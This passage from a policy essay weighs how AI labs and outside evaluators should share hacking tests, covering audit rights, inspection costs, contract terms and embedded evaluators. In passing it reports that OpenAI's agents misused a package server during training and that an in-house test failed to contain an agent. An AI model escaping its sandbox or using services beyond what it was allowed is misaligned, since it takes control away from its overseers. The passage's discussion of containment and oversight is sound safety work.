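A lab that audits its evaluator gains power over an organization whose results can embarrass the lab or delay a release. If the lab is unhappy with a result, it might invent reasons for more inspections, or halt a test that was going badly. METR took no payment from OpenAI, yet Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A commercial vendor that needs the lab's next contract would feel at least as much pressure.

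Contract terms can limit a lab's power over its vendor while preserving inspections. The audit right should cover containment but not scoring. A lab that halts a run should have to record its reason, and the vendor should be free to disclose the halt in its results. Disputes can go to an outside expert whom both companies chose when they signed the contract. Having an independent auditor inspect the vendor for all its clients would be better still, because no single lab could then use inspections as a threat.

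Joint audits also resolve most of the objection about cost. If each inspection occupied two of a vendor's employees for three days, and four labs each inspected twice a year, the vendor would lose 48 working days a year. That is about 4 percent of a five-person group's capacity, but less than half a percent for a firm of Irregular's size. Two joint inspections a year would take 12 days, or about 1 percent of the small group's capacity. The EU's rules already let banks pool their audits of a shared supplier. Insurance and a year of log storage would still be expensive for small evaluators, and a lab that wants independent tests from them should expect to pay for both.

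A lab and its vendor can agree on a specification despite short deadlines, because they can sign it when the vendor builds the scenario, often long before a model is ready. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a set of simulations, which leaves no time to negotiate a specification. Only the automated checks and a comparison of the final prompt with the specification have to happen in that time. New scenarios that arrive at the last minute are the exception, and a lab should wait for those.

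The contract can also ease the pressure that Irregular's chief executive cited. The delivery period should start only after the environment has passed its checks, and a delay caused by a failed check should carry no penalty. Penalizing every late delivery gives the vendor's engineers a reason to skip those checks.

### Outside evaluators on the lab's own machines

Some labs might prefer to run every hacking test themselves rather than negotiate contract terms and audit rights with vendors. They would then depend on their own staff to design tests that could delay their own products, and outsiders would have to take the results on trust. In-house tests can also fail to contain an agent, as OpenAI's did.

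A lab can bring in outside people without sending its model to outside machines. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun doing this for other kinds of assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR and lists independence as a requirement, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions. A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own six-week stay there.

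Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such arrangements on the grounds that evaluators who see only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper is right about the timing, since OpenAI's agents were already misusing the package server during training in May. But embedded evaluators might not have noticed either, because these pilots concern model behaviour more than network security. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's version appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

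For hacking tests, the vendor could write the scenarios and score the results while the lab supplied the machines. A lab like Anthropic, which blocks outgoing traffic across its computing clusters by default, would then have a second barrier behind every sandbox. The vendor would check the lab's network before each run, so the two would swap roles in the table of duties. Small evaluators would also no longer have to build and insure their own secure environments.

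The main drawback is that the lab would see the scenarios and could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. A vendor can hold back some scenarios until the day of the test, but it can't reuse a scenario many times at the same lab and still trust the scores. The vendor also needs its own copy of the transcripts and the right to publish the terms it worked under, or the lab could control what outsiders learn.

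Labs should therefore host routine tests that need neither internet access nor secret scenarios. Vendors should keep hosting tests that depend on secret scenarios, provided they can show the lab that they have a second barrier as strong as the lab's own.
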